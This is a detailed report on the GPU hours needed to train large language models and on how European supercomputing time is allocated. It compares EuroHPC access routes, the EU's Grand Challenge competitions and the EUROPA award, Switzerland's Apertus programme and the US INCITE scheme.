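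*EngGPT2* reports that all of post-training took 4,000 GPU hours, under 2% of the project's total, and ran at about 8% of the chips' peak speed. That share is a poor guide for models meant to reason at length before answering, because they go through much more reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 has an optional reasoning mode, but its published GPU hours don't include post-training. Until more public projects report post-training hours separately, a team can only estimate them by running a small trial and scaling up the result.

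### Frontier-scale in numbers

A training run is frontier-scale if it uses about as much compute as the leading laboratories' largest runs at the time. Those laboratories rarely publish their compute, so the comparison depends on outside estimates. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The table converts the training compute of Grok 4 and several open models into GPU hours on GH200 chips, assuming the 290 TFLOP/s per chip that Apertus sustained.

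| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | FLOP | GH200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 1.9 × 10^23 | 0.2 million |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.1 million |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6 million |
| Grok 4 | not public | not public | 5 × 10^26 | 476 million |

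The figures for SmolLM3 and Qwen3-8B come from *ÜberWeb*. The rows for open models cover only pretraining, while the estimate for Grok 4 includes reinforcement learning, so the gap in pretraining alone is somewhat smaller.

Grok 4 took about 80 times as much compute as Apertus 70B. A run of that size would occupy every GH200 in Alps for about five years, or all of JUPITER's chips for a little over two, with no interruptions and no other users. The estimate for Grok 4 is more than a year old, and the largest runs of 2026 have probably used more. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be large by the standards of public science but would use only about 2% of the compute of a leading company's 2025 model.

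### What 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity could train

The European Union's largest offer to a single model builder is up to 2.5% of overall EuroHPC computing capacity for one year. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) promised this share to the winner of a competition, who would use it to train an open model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters. The Commission has since chosen a consortium called EUROPA. The competition announcement gave no number of GPU hours, so the size of the award depends on what "overall capacity" means.

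EuroHPC JU's official count of 30,324 GPUs evidently leaves out JUPITER, since Leonardo, LUMI and MareNostrum 5 together account for nearly all of it. Over a year, 2.5% of those GPUs comes to

30,324 × 8,760 hours × 0.025 = 6.6 million GPU hours

Adding JUPITER's roughly 24,000 chips raises the total to 11.9 million GPU hours. But if the Commission meant 2.5% of only the EU's share of computing time, which is at most half, the totals fall to 3.3 million without JUPITER and 5.9 million with it. The award is therefore between about 3 and 12 million GPU hours, before any deduction for maintenance.

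The type of chip matters as much as the number of hours. The next table assumes a 400-billion-parameter mixture of experts that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, compared with one-eighteenth for DeepSeek-V3. It also assumes 66 TFLOP/s on the older chips, as for EngGPT2, and 200 TFLOP/s on the GH200, as in the 90-day Apertus estimate. The third row weights each GPU by its peak speed and treats all chips older than the H100 as A100s.

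| Reading of the 2.5% | GPU hours | FLOP | Training tokens it could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's half of the older machines | 3.3 million (A100) | 0.8 × 10^24 | 3 trillion |
| All of the older machines | 6.6 million (A100) | 1.6 × 10^24 | 7 trillion |
| Older machines and JUPITER, weighted by speed | 8 million (GH200) | 5.7 × 10^24 | 24 trillion |
| Older machines and JUPITER, every GPU counted alike | 11.9 million (GH200) | 8.5 × 10^24 | 35 trillion |

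The Commission promised time on "AI-optimised" supercomputers, which makes the lower two rows more plausible than the upper two. If the third row is right, the consortium could train its model on 15 trillion tokens, as many as were used for Apertus, in about 5 million GPU hours. That would leave 3 million for experiments and reinforcement learning, which is tight but workable for an experienced team. If the hours are on A100s, the same run would not fit in the allocation.

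Training a dense model of 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 50 million GPU hours. That is more than four times the highest estimate of the computing time available. The Commission's announcement points applicants towards mixture-of-experts models.

The competition's title calls the result a "frontier" model, but its threshold of 400 billion parameters sets no minimum for training compute. Even on the most generous reading, the award provides less than 2% of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Unless EUROPA gets much more computing time elsewhere, its model can meet the Commission's size requirement and still be far from frontier scale.

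## Applying for computing time on European supercomputers

Once a team has estimated the GPU hours it needs, it must apply for them. EuroHPC JU grants computing time through eight standing routes, called access modes, and the countries that host its machines hold their own calls. The team has to check its eligibility, choose a route, test its code and write a proposal, roughly in that order.

### Who may apply, and to which authority

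Eligibility depends on where the applicant is established and when the machine was bought. For machines acquired after 2020, EuroHPC JU accepts researchers from universities, public bodies and industry in EU member states and in countries associated with the EU's Horizon Europe or Digital Europe funding programmes. For older machines, association with the earlier Horizon 2020 programme is enough. Countries eligible for those machines include Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Israel, Ukraine and Tunisia. A team outside the EU may therefore qualify for one supercomputer but not another.

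The routes open to an applicant also depend on the type of organisation. Universities, research institutes and public authorities use the scientific routes. A company can use the main scientific route for AI only if it is part of a research project funded by an EU programme. Other companies can use three industrial routes, which are free for small and medium-sized AI firms, including start-ups. Larger firms can buy time on commercial terms, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*.

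EuroHPC JU divides its share of each machine, at most half, among its access routes. *AI Factories Access Policy*, a set of its slides from June 2025, reserves up to 30% of that share for industrial AI and up to 25% for AI in science. The table applies these limits to the 4,480 H100 chips of MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, assuming that EuroHPC JU holds a full half and that the chips run continuously.

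| Who distributes the time | Share of the machine | GPU hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spain and its partners | 50% | 19.6 million |
| EuroHPC JU, industrial AI routes | up to 15% | 5.9 million |
| EuroHPC JU, AI for Science route | up to 12.5% | 4.9 million |
| EuroHPC JU, all other routes | at least 22.5% | 8.8 million |

Maintenance and failures make the real totals lower. The Apertus 70B run took 6 million GPU hours, enough to use up a year of either AI quota.

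In Spain, researchers can apply for national computing time through the Spanish Supercomputing Network (RES), which links 14 sites. RES holds open, competitive calls three times a year, according to BSC AI Factory's *HPC Access*, and its reviewers judge scientific excellence and technical feasibility. A university group in Valencia that wants to train a small Spanish-language model can apply both to RES and to EuroHPC JU, whose AI for Science route had six deadlines in 2026. A group in a country that hosts no large machine has fewer chances to apply, since national calls mainly serve the countries that paid for the hardware.

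### The eight routes compared

The waiting times and durations in the next table come from EuroHPC JU's calls. Sizes marked with an asterisk come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, slides from autumn 2025 by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre. The calls set the sizes for each machine and change them as capacity fills, so the ranges are only a guide.

| Route | Intended for | Size | Longest wait | Allocation lasts |
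|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Companies new to supercomputers | 5,000 GPU hours* | 2 working days | 1–3 months |
| Fast Lane | Small firms with some experience | up to 50,000 GPU hours | 4 working days | 1–3 months |
| Large Scale | Companies with big AI projects | over 50,000 GPU hours | 10 working days after a deadline | 3, 6 or 12 months |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Researchers, public bodies, companies in EU projects | 20,000–90,000 node hours* | 1 month after a deadline | 6 months |
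| Benchmark | Teams testing code before a large request | 200–2,500 node hours* | 2–3 weeks | up to 3 months |
| Development | Teams writing or adapting code | 800–4,500 node hours* | 2–3 weeks | 12 months |
| Regular | Large projects in any field | 20,000–1.8 million node hours* | 4 months after a deadline | 12 months |
| Extreme Scale | The largest projects in any field | 100,000–3 million node hours* | 6 months after a deadline | 12 months |

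The industrial routes allocate time in GPU hours and the others in node hours. At four GPUs per node, the AI for Science maximum of 90,000 node hours is about 360,000 GPU hours. The upper limits for Regular and Extreme Scale also cover nodes without GPUs, and the maximum on a GPU machine is far lower.

### Routes for companies

Playground is the simplest access mode. Under EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), a company submits a brief application explaining why its project fits the call. Staff check only that the application is eligible and that the work is technically feasible. They review applications in the order they arrive and do not rank them against each other. The company gets access to one machine and guidance from the AI Factory that hosts it. The allocation of 5,000 GPU hours is enough to adapt a program and measure its speed, or to fine-tune an existing model,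 but not to pretrain a useful one.

Fast Lane works much the same way for firms that already know how to use a supercomputer. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* sets the limit at 50,000 GPU hours. The Czech slides list 5,000 hours beside a two-day decision time, which is Playground's, so that figure is not Fast Lane's limit. At 200 TFLOP/s per chip, the cautious estimate for H100s, 50,000 GPU hours provide 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That could train a model with 3 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. Spread over three months, those hours would keep only 23 GPUs busy.

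Large Scale is the industrial route for pretraining larger models. It has two application deadlines a month. Projects can last up to one year, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. According to the 2025 slides, a company that has won an award under a challenge of the EIC Accelerator, an EU funding scheme for start-ups, skips the Industrial Innovation Group's evaluation and goes to the front of the queue.

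The ten-day decision is quick for a grant that can total millions of GPU hours. Cloud companies also ask large customers to reserve in advance, and a firm that wants thousands of H100s may not be able to get them within two weeks.

### Routes for researchers

The natural starting point for a university that wants to train a language model is EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), which is explicitly open to foundation models and large language models. The call offers time on LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and MeluXina. According to EuroHPC JU's slides, each machine has a fixed allocation of node hours, so the team's choice of machine determines how much time it gets.

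This route offers at most 360,000 GPU hours, and how much training that allows depends heavily on the chip. At the speed EngGPT2's developers reached on A100s, it would be enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on a little under 2 trillion tokens. On H100s at 200 TFLOP/s, the same model could train on more than 5 trillion tokens. Both estimates assume that no hours are spent on experiments.

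Regular Access suits bigger or longer projects, but the wait is longer. Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for Regular Access Mode* (2025), a team that applied by 28 March 2025 got a decision at the end of July and could start on 15 August. A team that missed that deadline could apply by 5 September and start in mid-February 2026. The call has separate tracks for academics, public administrations and companies doing open research.

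The Czech slides list how much GPU time Regular Access offered and the most one project could request. The last column assumes four GPUs per node.

| Machine | Node hours on offer | Most per project | In GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 527,040 | 220,000 | 880,000 |
| Leonardo | 342,092 | 220,000 | 880,000 |
| LUMI | 309,181 | 150,000 | 600,000 |
| MareNostrum 5 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |

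Including four smaller machines, the call offered about 1.6 million node hours of GPU time, or between 6 and 7 million GPU hours. Much of it was on A100s and AMD chips of the same period. A single Apertus run would have taken nearly all of it, leaving almost nothing for the physicists, biologists and climate scientists who apply through the same call. At 200 TFLOP/s per GPU, the largest award on JUPITER would provide about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of what Apertus 70B needed.

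Extreme Scale is for requests too large for Regular Access. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale Access call* offers time on LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and JUPITER to science, industry and the public sector. An older version of the call on LUMI's site limited a team to one award at a time and allowed a continuation of at most one more year, subject to an assessment of the first year. A team planning a two-year project would need to check whether these limits still apply.

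### A 6-million-hour run on MareNostrum 5

The industrial routes have a further limit that a company can easily overlook. EuroHPC JU caps how many GPU hours Large Scale projects can draw from each machine per month. Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, a funding database's copy of the official call, gives the cap for MareNostrum 5 as 339,000 GPU hours a month and the most per proposal as 4,644,864. A proposal must last at least as long as

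duration in months = GPU hours requested / GPU hours available per month

For a start-up that wanted to repeat the main Apertus run of 6 million GPU hours, the result is

6,000,000 / 339,000 = 17.7 months

That is well beyond the one-year limit, and the request also exceeds the maximum per proposal. With the 8.8 million hours the Apertus team thought realistic, the run would take 26 months.

The start-up could draw at most 12 × 339,000, or about 4.1 million, GPU hours in a year. At 200 TFLOP/s per GPU, that is 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is enough to train a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens, less than half as many as Apertus was trained on, or a mixture of experts with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters on about 13 trillion. Either run would use the full allocation, so the company would have to find the hours for its experiments elsewhere.

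The monthly cap also affects how the job runs. It equals about 464 chips running continuously, a tenth of the machine. A company could use 2,000 chips for a week, but would then have to wait for the next month's hours. Since teams accept some loss of efficiency on large numbers of chips only to finish sooner, a tight monthly cap favours smaller jobs that run continuously.

The maximum of 4,644,864 hours per proposal does not fit the cap of 339,000 hours a month. In the call's example, a request for the maximum takes 12 months, but at the cap it would take 13.7. The example works at 387,072 hours a month, so EuroHPC JU may have lowered the cap without updating the text. That older number is exactly 12% of the hours MareNostrum 5's GPUs can supply in a 30-day month, which matches the industrial quota of 15% of the machine if about 80% of the time is usable. If EuroHPC JU calculated it that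 way, a single company at the maximum would use the machine's entire industrial quota for a year.

The calculation is theoretical for now because, according to a notice in the same 2026 copy of the call, MareNostrum and the GPU section of LUMI are closed to new allocations due to exceptionally high demand. The call also covers Leonardo and JUPITER, each with its own cap.

A run of 6 million GPU hours fits better under Extreme Scale. On nodes with four GPUs, it takes 1.5 million node hours, which is within the upper limit of 3 million given in the Czech slides, although the limit for GPU nodes may be lower. A team that applied by the October 2026 deadline would get a decision by April 2027, and its year of access would end in spring 2028. The only other European route to that much computing time is a prize competition such as the one that EUROPA won.

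### Preparing and writing the application

Before making a large request, a team needs measurements from the machine it wants to use, which it can get through Benchmark Access. EuroHPC JU expects the team to include the results in a later Regular or Extreme Scale proposal (*Call for Proposals for Benchmark Access*, 2025). Development Access gives researchers a year to adapt and optimise their code, including AI methods (EuroHPC JU, *Call for Proposals for Development Access*, 2025). Companies can use Playground instead. EPICURE, an EU-backed support project, offers free help. According to IT4Innovations, its engineers help teams optimise code, measure its performance and scale it up.

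The most useful measurement is the number of tokens per second on one node and then on 8, 64 and more. It shows how much speed per node the program loses as it uses more nodes, and it gives the team a measured figure for the GPU-hour formula. Reviewers will trust a speed measured on JUPITER far more than one from a chip maker's specifications.

A university might request JUPITER time under Regular Access to train an open model with 8 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. The run would take 1.44 × 10^23 FLOP. If the team measures 200 TFLOP/s per chip, it needs 200,000 GPU hours, or 50,000 node hours. It might add 10,000 node hours for testing recipes and 15,000 for restarts, fine-tuning and evaluation. The total would be 75,000 node hours, about a third of the most one project could request on JUPITER. The main run would last 33 days on 256 chips, which leaves ample time within the year.

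The applicant enters the information in an online form. For Regular Access, EuroHPC JU supplies a template for the project's scope and plan. The Czech centre advises applicants to explain how the project would go beyond the state of the art, why it needs the chosen route, whether the software performs well enough, and which milestone each part of the request serves. It stresses that all of this must be in the written application, because outside reviewers and most panel members rely on it. In the example above, the 10,000 node hours for testing would need their own justification, such as a comparison of two data mixtures, and a date by which the team will choose between them.

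### How reviewers decide

Technical experts assess whether each proposal's code can run on the chosen machine and whether the request is suitable for it. A team whose software has only run on Nvidia chips would have trouble justifying a large request on LUMI, which uses AMD chips. Proposals for Playground, Fast Lane, Benchmark and Development access need only be eligible and technically feasible.

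Scientific experts also score proposals for AI for Science, Regular Scale and Extreme Scale on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of the implementation. The innovation group that handles Large Scale considers only innovation and impact. Releasing the model is not a separate criterion, so an applicant who promises open weights and data has to argue that the release will increase the project's impact.

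The routes also differ in how they choose among good proposals. For Regular Access, a committee of scientists and engineers ranks the proposals, and the highest-ranked receive time. AI for Science uses a threshold. According to EuroHPC JU slides from November 2024, two experts read each proposal under the mode's predecessor, no panel met, and every proposal above the threshold received time in order of arrival. The present call still allocates time in order of arrival. If the machine fills up before the last day, an excellent proposal sent that day can therefore miss out on time when an adequate one sent earlier received it.

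The threshold allows an answer within a month because nobody has to compare a language model with a protein model. But it gives the official little control over what the machine's AI quota produces. The AI for Science reviewers read proposals one at a time, so they cannot choose one strong model over five similar ones, as the Regular Access committee can.

According to the 2025 slides, AI for Science applications from EU-funded research projects pass without further evaluation and have priority, but under the present call, experts review all proposals. Teams with EU funding can ask EuroHPC JU which rule applies, and teams without it may find that some of the hours go to others first.

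### Duties after the award

Reporting requirements depend on the access route. Regular Access projects must submit a final report within three months of their allocation ending. Large Scale projects must also submit a progress report, and even Playground users must file a final report. Officials can use final reports to check whether a team consumed its hours and met its milestones, but by then the computing time has been used. A progress report halfway through a 12-month allocation is more useful, because the centre can still ask why a project has barely started.

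The open-science requirement on the scientific routes applies to the results of the work, and for a language model, publishing only a paper might satisfy it. A team that plans to release weights, data and code would benefit from saying so in the proposal, where it can count towards impact.

### Where applications go wrong

A late or misdirected application can lose a team its place before anyone reads the proposal. EuroHPC JU's calls close at 10:00 a.m., and Czech applicants used to national deadlines need a reminder from their own centre. Universities that apply for Large Scale, and start-ups that apply for AI for Science without an EU research project, have chosen the wrong route and may lose weeks.

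Applicants also risk relying on out-of-date information. In June 2026, slides hosted by EUSPA still gave 12 months for an AI for Science allocation, while the call gave six. Deadlines also change. LUMI's site gave the spring 2026 deadline for Extreme Scale as 27 April, while IT4Innovations gave 4 May. The current call on EuroHPC JU's own site is the only safe source for any figure that affects an applicant's plan.

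A team may also choose a machine that has no room. EuroHPC JU warns that heavy demand may limit the availability of some sections of a machine, and asks applicants to choose from the rest. A team that switches from MareNostrum 5 to Leonardo at the last minute gets older chips and needs perhaps three times as many GPU hours for the same training. The small test routes can also fill up. Benchmark Access awards time in order of arrival until a monthly quota runs out, and gives an applicant's second proposal lower priority than other applicants' first. The Development Access call with deadlines throughout 2026 lists JUPITER's GPU section as currently unavailable.

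AI for Science allocations last at most six months and start within a month of the application deadline, so a team that then spends two months cleaning text has four left for training. Because the next deadline is never more than about two and a half months away, a team whose data are not ready is usually better off waiting for it.

### Demand and the start-ups' complaints

The total of about 145 million node hours awarded by early 2026 is a poor guide to an applicant's chances, because it excludes refused applications. Demand seems to be heavy, though. Two of the largest GPU machines stopped taking new industrial projects, and the test routes have quotas because of the number of proposals. CESGA, the supercomputing centre of Galicia in Spain, reported that a call for small companies working on generative AI reached its limit of 250 proposals in less than 24 hours. FFplus, an EU-backed programme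 that funds studies using supercomputers, ran the call. It is unclear how many more companies would have applied without the limit, and some of the 250 may have been more interested in the funding than in the computing time.

Start-ups had doubts about public supercomputers from the beginning. When the EU first opened its machines to them, The Economist's *Europe wants startups to do AI with supercomputers* called the idea appealing on paper but "fraught in practice". The Commission accepted part of the criticism. Science|Business' *Commission proposes 'artificial intelligence factories'* reported that EuroHPC JU was already creating a separate category for AI, because the application process had been designed for scientific projects. One start-up representative told Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* that many young firms might not need so much computing power, but that an easy application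 would encourage them to try it.

The first AI route, which opened in 2024, served companies and public bodies through one call, and the fastest access it offered was within a month of each deadline (EuroHPC JU, 2024). In April 2025 EuroHPC JU split off the three industrial routes. That November, in a statement for the Web Summit technology conference, it said that the process had become faster and simpler and that firms could start within a few days through Playground and Fast Lane (EuroHPC JU, 2025). These are target times, and even if EuroHPC JU meets them, a quick decision does not help a company whose chosen machine is closed.

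The complaint that supercomputers don't suit start-ups is harder to answer. *It's Time to Rethink the Cloud-HPC Divide* (2025) describes supercomputers as built for experts in parallel programming, who set up their own software and adapt it to the machine. A start-up used to the cloud expects ready-made services and a server that stays on. The mismatch matters less for a team pretraining a model than for one that wants to offer a chatbot to customers, because long training jobs suit a supercomputer better than most of what start-ups do.

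The size of the machines limits what a company can do even when its application succeeds. In *The European Union's AI Factories*, Lemke and Schneider (2025) judged the 13 factories selected before October 2025 to be suited to research that trains medium-sized models. The monthly caps and the Regular Access limits support that judgement. Playtech's *Gigafabricile AI ale Europei* (November 2026), an article for Romanian start-ups, reported that companies could already apply for time but that not every AI Factory was running or had free places. EuroHPC JU held an online session that month to explain to applicants the industrial and scientific AI calls and how they are evaluated.

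## How governments decide who gets very large allocations

EuroHPC JU's regular access routes are too small or too slow for most teams that want to pretrain a large general-purpose model, so governments that want one usually choose the developer through a separate process. The European Commission has held two competitions with computing time as the main prize. Switzerland gave a block of hours to a programme run by its own universities, while the United States still relies mostly on annual peer review, in which scientists score proposals from all fields against each other. Under any of these methods, officials have to decide how many projects to back, because the hours used by one large training run could support dozens of ordinary projects.

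### Four winners in 2024

The Commission launched its first competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, in November 2023. AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project that organises AI competitions, ran it with EuroHPC JU. The rules in AI-BOOST's *Large AI Grand Challenge* limited entry to small and medium-sized companies that applied alone, were established in the EU and had already worked on large-scale models. A company could submit one proposal for LUMI and another for Leonardo, but could win only once.

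Each winner got €250,000 and 2 million GPU hours to use within 12 months. At the earlier estimate of €0.80 per GPU hour for the first EuroHPC machines, the computing time was worth about €1.6 million, more than six times the cash.

The competition drew 94 proposals, according to LUMI. Companies could apply until 13 February 2024, and the Commission announced four winners on 26 June (Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC’s Large AI Grand Challenge*). About one proposal in 24 succeeded, though a company's odds may have been somewhat better if some firms entered twice.

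The winners had different plans. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology firm, wanted to serve speakers of Baltic and Slavic languages. Unbabel, from Portugal, combined machine and human translation and planned to cover all 24 official EU languages. Lingua Custodia, from France, worked on language processing for finance, and Textgain, from Belgium, worked on detecting hate speech. After the 12 months, each had to release its model under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish its research findings. A winner could satisfy the terms without releasing a model, and a licence that forbids commercial use does not meet the usual definition of open source.

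Tilde has the clearest result. In September 2025 it released TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on LUMI, under a licence that permits commercial use, which is more than the rules asked for. Tilde trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, so the run took roughly

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP

If the run used the whole award, each GPU averaged about 50 TFLOP/s, which is plausible for LUMI's AMD chips. This suggests that the run used nearly all of the award.

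Lingua Custodia renamed itself Dragon LLM and in 2025 released an open model with between 3 and 4 billion parameters, built on an experimental design meant to process long texts more efficiently. The other two winners' results are harder to trace. Unbabel developed its best-known open models, the EuroLLM series, with the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon and other partners. They trained the models on MareNostrum 5 under separate allocations, so the models can't count as products of the prize. TransPerfect, an American translation company, bought Unbabel in 2025. Textgain appears not to have released a large general-purpose model, but it didn't promise one in its proposal.

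These results were modest partly because the awards were small. EngGPT2's developers reached 66 TFLOP/s per chip on A100s. At that speed, 2 million GPU hours provide about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a thirteenth of the compute used for Apertus 70B. All four awards together would have covered less than a third of the Apertus run.

### One winner in 2026

The Commission changed nearly every rule for its second competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The conditions in the table come mainly from *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), a notice from Cineca, the Italian centre that operates Leonardo.

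| | Large AI Grand Challenge (2024) | Frontier AI Grand Challenge (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Winners | 4 | 1 |
| Who could lead | a small or medium-sized company, alone | any company established and controlled in the EU, with or without partners |
| Experience required | work on large-scale models | models with more than 100 billion parameters, and expertise in all official EU languages |
| Minimum size of the new model | none | 400 billion parameters |
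| Computing time per winner | 2 million GPU hours | up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year |
| Cash per winner | €250,000 | none announced |
| What the winner must publish | a model for non-commercial use, or findings | open weights and architecture |
| From deadline to result | 19 weeks | under 10 weeks |

By the earlier estimates, 2.5% of capacity is between 3 and 12 million GPU hours, most plausibly equivalent to about 8 million hours on GH200 chips. The four winners in 2024 received the same number of hours in total, but on chips that do about a third as much work per hour. One team therefore gets roughly 12 times the compute of a single 2024 winner.

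The Commission wanted a model that could outperform state-of-the-art systems on "a range of relevant tasks" (European Commission), and it expected public authorities, scientists and businesses in sectors such as manufacturing and healthcare to use it. EuroHPC JU (2026) had a more modest aim and said it was taking part because access to its machines would help ensure that companies can develop and train frontier systems within Europe.

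The experience requirement excluded far more applicants than the size of the prize did. Few companies under EU control have trained a model with over 100 billion parameters. Aleph Alpha, once Germany's best-known model builder, would have had trouble meeting the requirement to be under EU control after the Canadian company Cohere acquired it in April 2026, the month applications closed. A university could join a bid but not lead it. The Apertus team would have been ineligible to lead for reasons including that it is Swiss, is public and had trained no model above 70 billion parameters.

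The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an industry group, described the rules even more strictly in its *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, saying that applicants needed experience with models of at least 400 billion parameters. It probably confused the required experience with the size of the model applicants had to propose, because the eventual winner had built nothing that large.

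### EUROPA and Domyn

On 19 June 2026, about a month later than planned, the Commission announced that a consortium called EUROPA had won (European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026)). The consortium is led by Domyn, a Milan company founded in 2016 as iGenius, which sells language models to banks, governments, defence contractors and other regulated customers. In the announcement, the Commission did not name the other members or say how many proposals it had received. Marchandon reported for Reuters, in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*, that Domyn set up the consortium with Germany's Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large applied research organisation. Neither Domyn nor the Commission named any other partners in June.

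According to Trabucchi's *Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, the reviewers found Domyn's proposal the most convincing for its strategic vision, ability to deliver and potential impact. French observers wondered why the winner was not Mistral, Europe's best-known AI company. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* pointed to Domyn's long specialisation in models that customers run on their own hardware, Fraunhofer's participation and Domyn's own computing cluster, but these are the outlet's inferences. It is unclear whether Mistral entered.

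Domyn had the required experience. Its earlier models include Colosseum-355B and Domyn-Large, which have 355 billion and 263 billion parameters (heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*). The company has compared Domyn-Large with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two American models from 2024, but no outsider has reproduced the results (Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*). This record shows that Domyn can complete a large training run, but it is weaker evidence that the company can beat the systems of 2027.

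#### Nvidia's role

Nvidia is Domyn's supplier and technical partner but has not been named as a member of the consortium. According to heise online, Domyn develops its technology with Nvidia under the chip maker's programme for "sovereign" European AI, and Nvidia distributes Domyn's earlier models as ready-to-run software packages. The two companies also worked with Vertiv, a maker of power and cooling equipment, on Colosseum, Domyn's supercomputer in southern Italy.

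Colosseum has 5,760 Blackwell chips, in 80 racks of 72. At 2,250 TFLOP/s each, the speed Nvidia's comparable B200 reaches with 16-bit numbers, they add up to about 13 exaflops. Domyn rates the machine at 115 exaflops, which must refer to much less precise numbers than pretraining normally uses. This rating measures something different from that of JUPITER, Europe's first exascale machine, so Colosseum is not a hundred times as fast, although its rating is about a hundred times as high.

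The public award, 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity, is equivalent to about 1,360 GPUs for a year. Even at 13 exaflops, Domyn's own machine, Colosseum, would have almost ten times the combined peak speed of those GPUs if they were all GH200s, and could match the whole award in about five weeks. Colosseum contradicts the claim in AI Central's newsletter article *Sovereign Compute* that no European private company had independently replicated the 2.5%. So does the article's own figure of 13,800 GPUs for Mistral's new data centre near Paris.

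It is unclear how much of Colosseum is available for EUROPA. Stanciuc reported in August that Domyn had raised about $1.1 billion, 90% of it debt, to expand the machine, and its lenders will expect income from customers. If Domyn trains the model mostly on Colosseum, the public hours will have served mainly as an endorsement. If it uses only the public hours, the model will be trained with a small fraction of the compute used for the American models it is supposed to match. The Commission could find out which happened by asking for a breakdown of hours by machine when the project ends.

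#### Ownership and licence

Domyn's backers include G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, alongside Eurizon Capital, Rabobank and BNY (Marchandon). Domyn's statement about the award describes the company's supercomputer as a partnership with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates (Domyn, 2026). The Commission evidently considered Domyn to be under EU control, as the rules required. Domyn declined to disclose the details of its funding, so outsiders cannot tell how large the foreign stakes are. Even when a partly Emirati-financed company trains a model in Europe on American chips, European users get weights that no foreign government can switch off, which was probably the main purpose.

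The rules require open weights and an open architecture. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, went further and promised Reuters a fully open-source, reproducible model that companies and governments can run on their own hardware at no cost. Clubic noted in late June that nobody had publicly settled whether "open source" would cover the data, or which licence would apply.

Domyn's data plans may make the promise harder to keep. Sharka said the company would gather data from institutions and expected the first agreements with governments within weeks. Government archives could be especially valuable for languages with little text online, such as Maltese and Irish. But ministries may not let Domyn republish the data they supply, in which case EUROPA would release an open-weight model that outsiders could not rebuild.

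#### Progress since June

Sharka promised the model within a year, by about June 2027. Clubic advised treating that as an ambition, given the 24 languages, the shared infrastructure and a consortium spread over several countries. Domyn's *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026), posted in July, described meetings between Sharka and two European commissioners, Ekaterina Zaharieva and Henna Virkkunen. It gave no start date for training and mentioned no signed data agreement. The August financing was for hardware.

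EUROPA's schedule also limits which machines it can use. The award gives access to Europe's exascale supercomputers, but the second, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EUROPA has to finish by June of that year, so it can plan only on using JUPITER. A 90-day training run like Apertus's, followed by several months of post-training and testing, would have to begin around the start of 2027.

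### A standing programme in Switzerland

Switzerland allocated computing time for its national model without holding a competition. EPFL and ETH Zurich, the two federal institutes of technology, lead the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme that began in late 2023. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) committed over 10 million GPU hours on its Alps supercomputer to the initiative, and the ETH Board, which oversees both universities, provides funding. Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company, is a partner and offers the model to its business customers (*Apertus*).

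The hours also go to research on foundation models for particular fields, so the programme has to divide them between its main language model and smaller projects. Institutions that know each other well make those decisions among themselves. The engineers who operate Alps also worked on the training run, which helps explain why they were willing to move servers and extend time limits for it.

The programme released Apertus in September 2025 with its weights, data recipes, code and intermediate checkpoints, under a licence that allows commercial use. The 9 million GPU hours for Apertus 1.5 and the 6 million for the first large run take the language models alone well past the original 10 million. Because the programme continued, its engineers could apply what they learned from one run to the next. A prize winner has no assurance of continuing after its year ends, and its staff may leave or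 its owners may sell the company, as Unbabel's did.

Unlike a competition, a programme of this kind gives outsiders no chance to propose a better plan, and it lets the universities that benefit from the computing hours help judge whether it succeeded. Openness partly makes up for these weaknesses, because anyone can inspect the results. The arrangement also suits a small country where two universities and one computing centre employ most of the people able to train such a model. In Germany or France, choosing the institution would cause a political fight.

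### The United States: peer review, a shared pool and a national mission

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has run INCITE, the longest-established scheme for very large allocations, since 2003. The scheme distributes about 60% of the time on the department's leading open-science computers, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. Researchers from universities, companies and laboratories anywhere in the world can apply once a year. Panels of scientists judge the proposed research, and the computing centres check whether the applicants' software can use the machine well.

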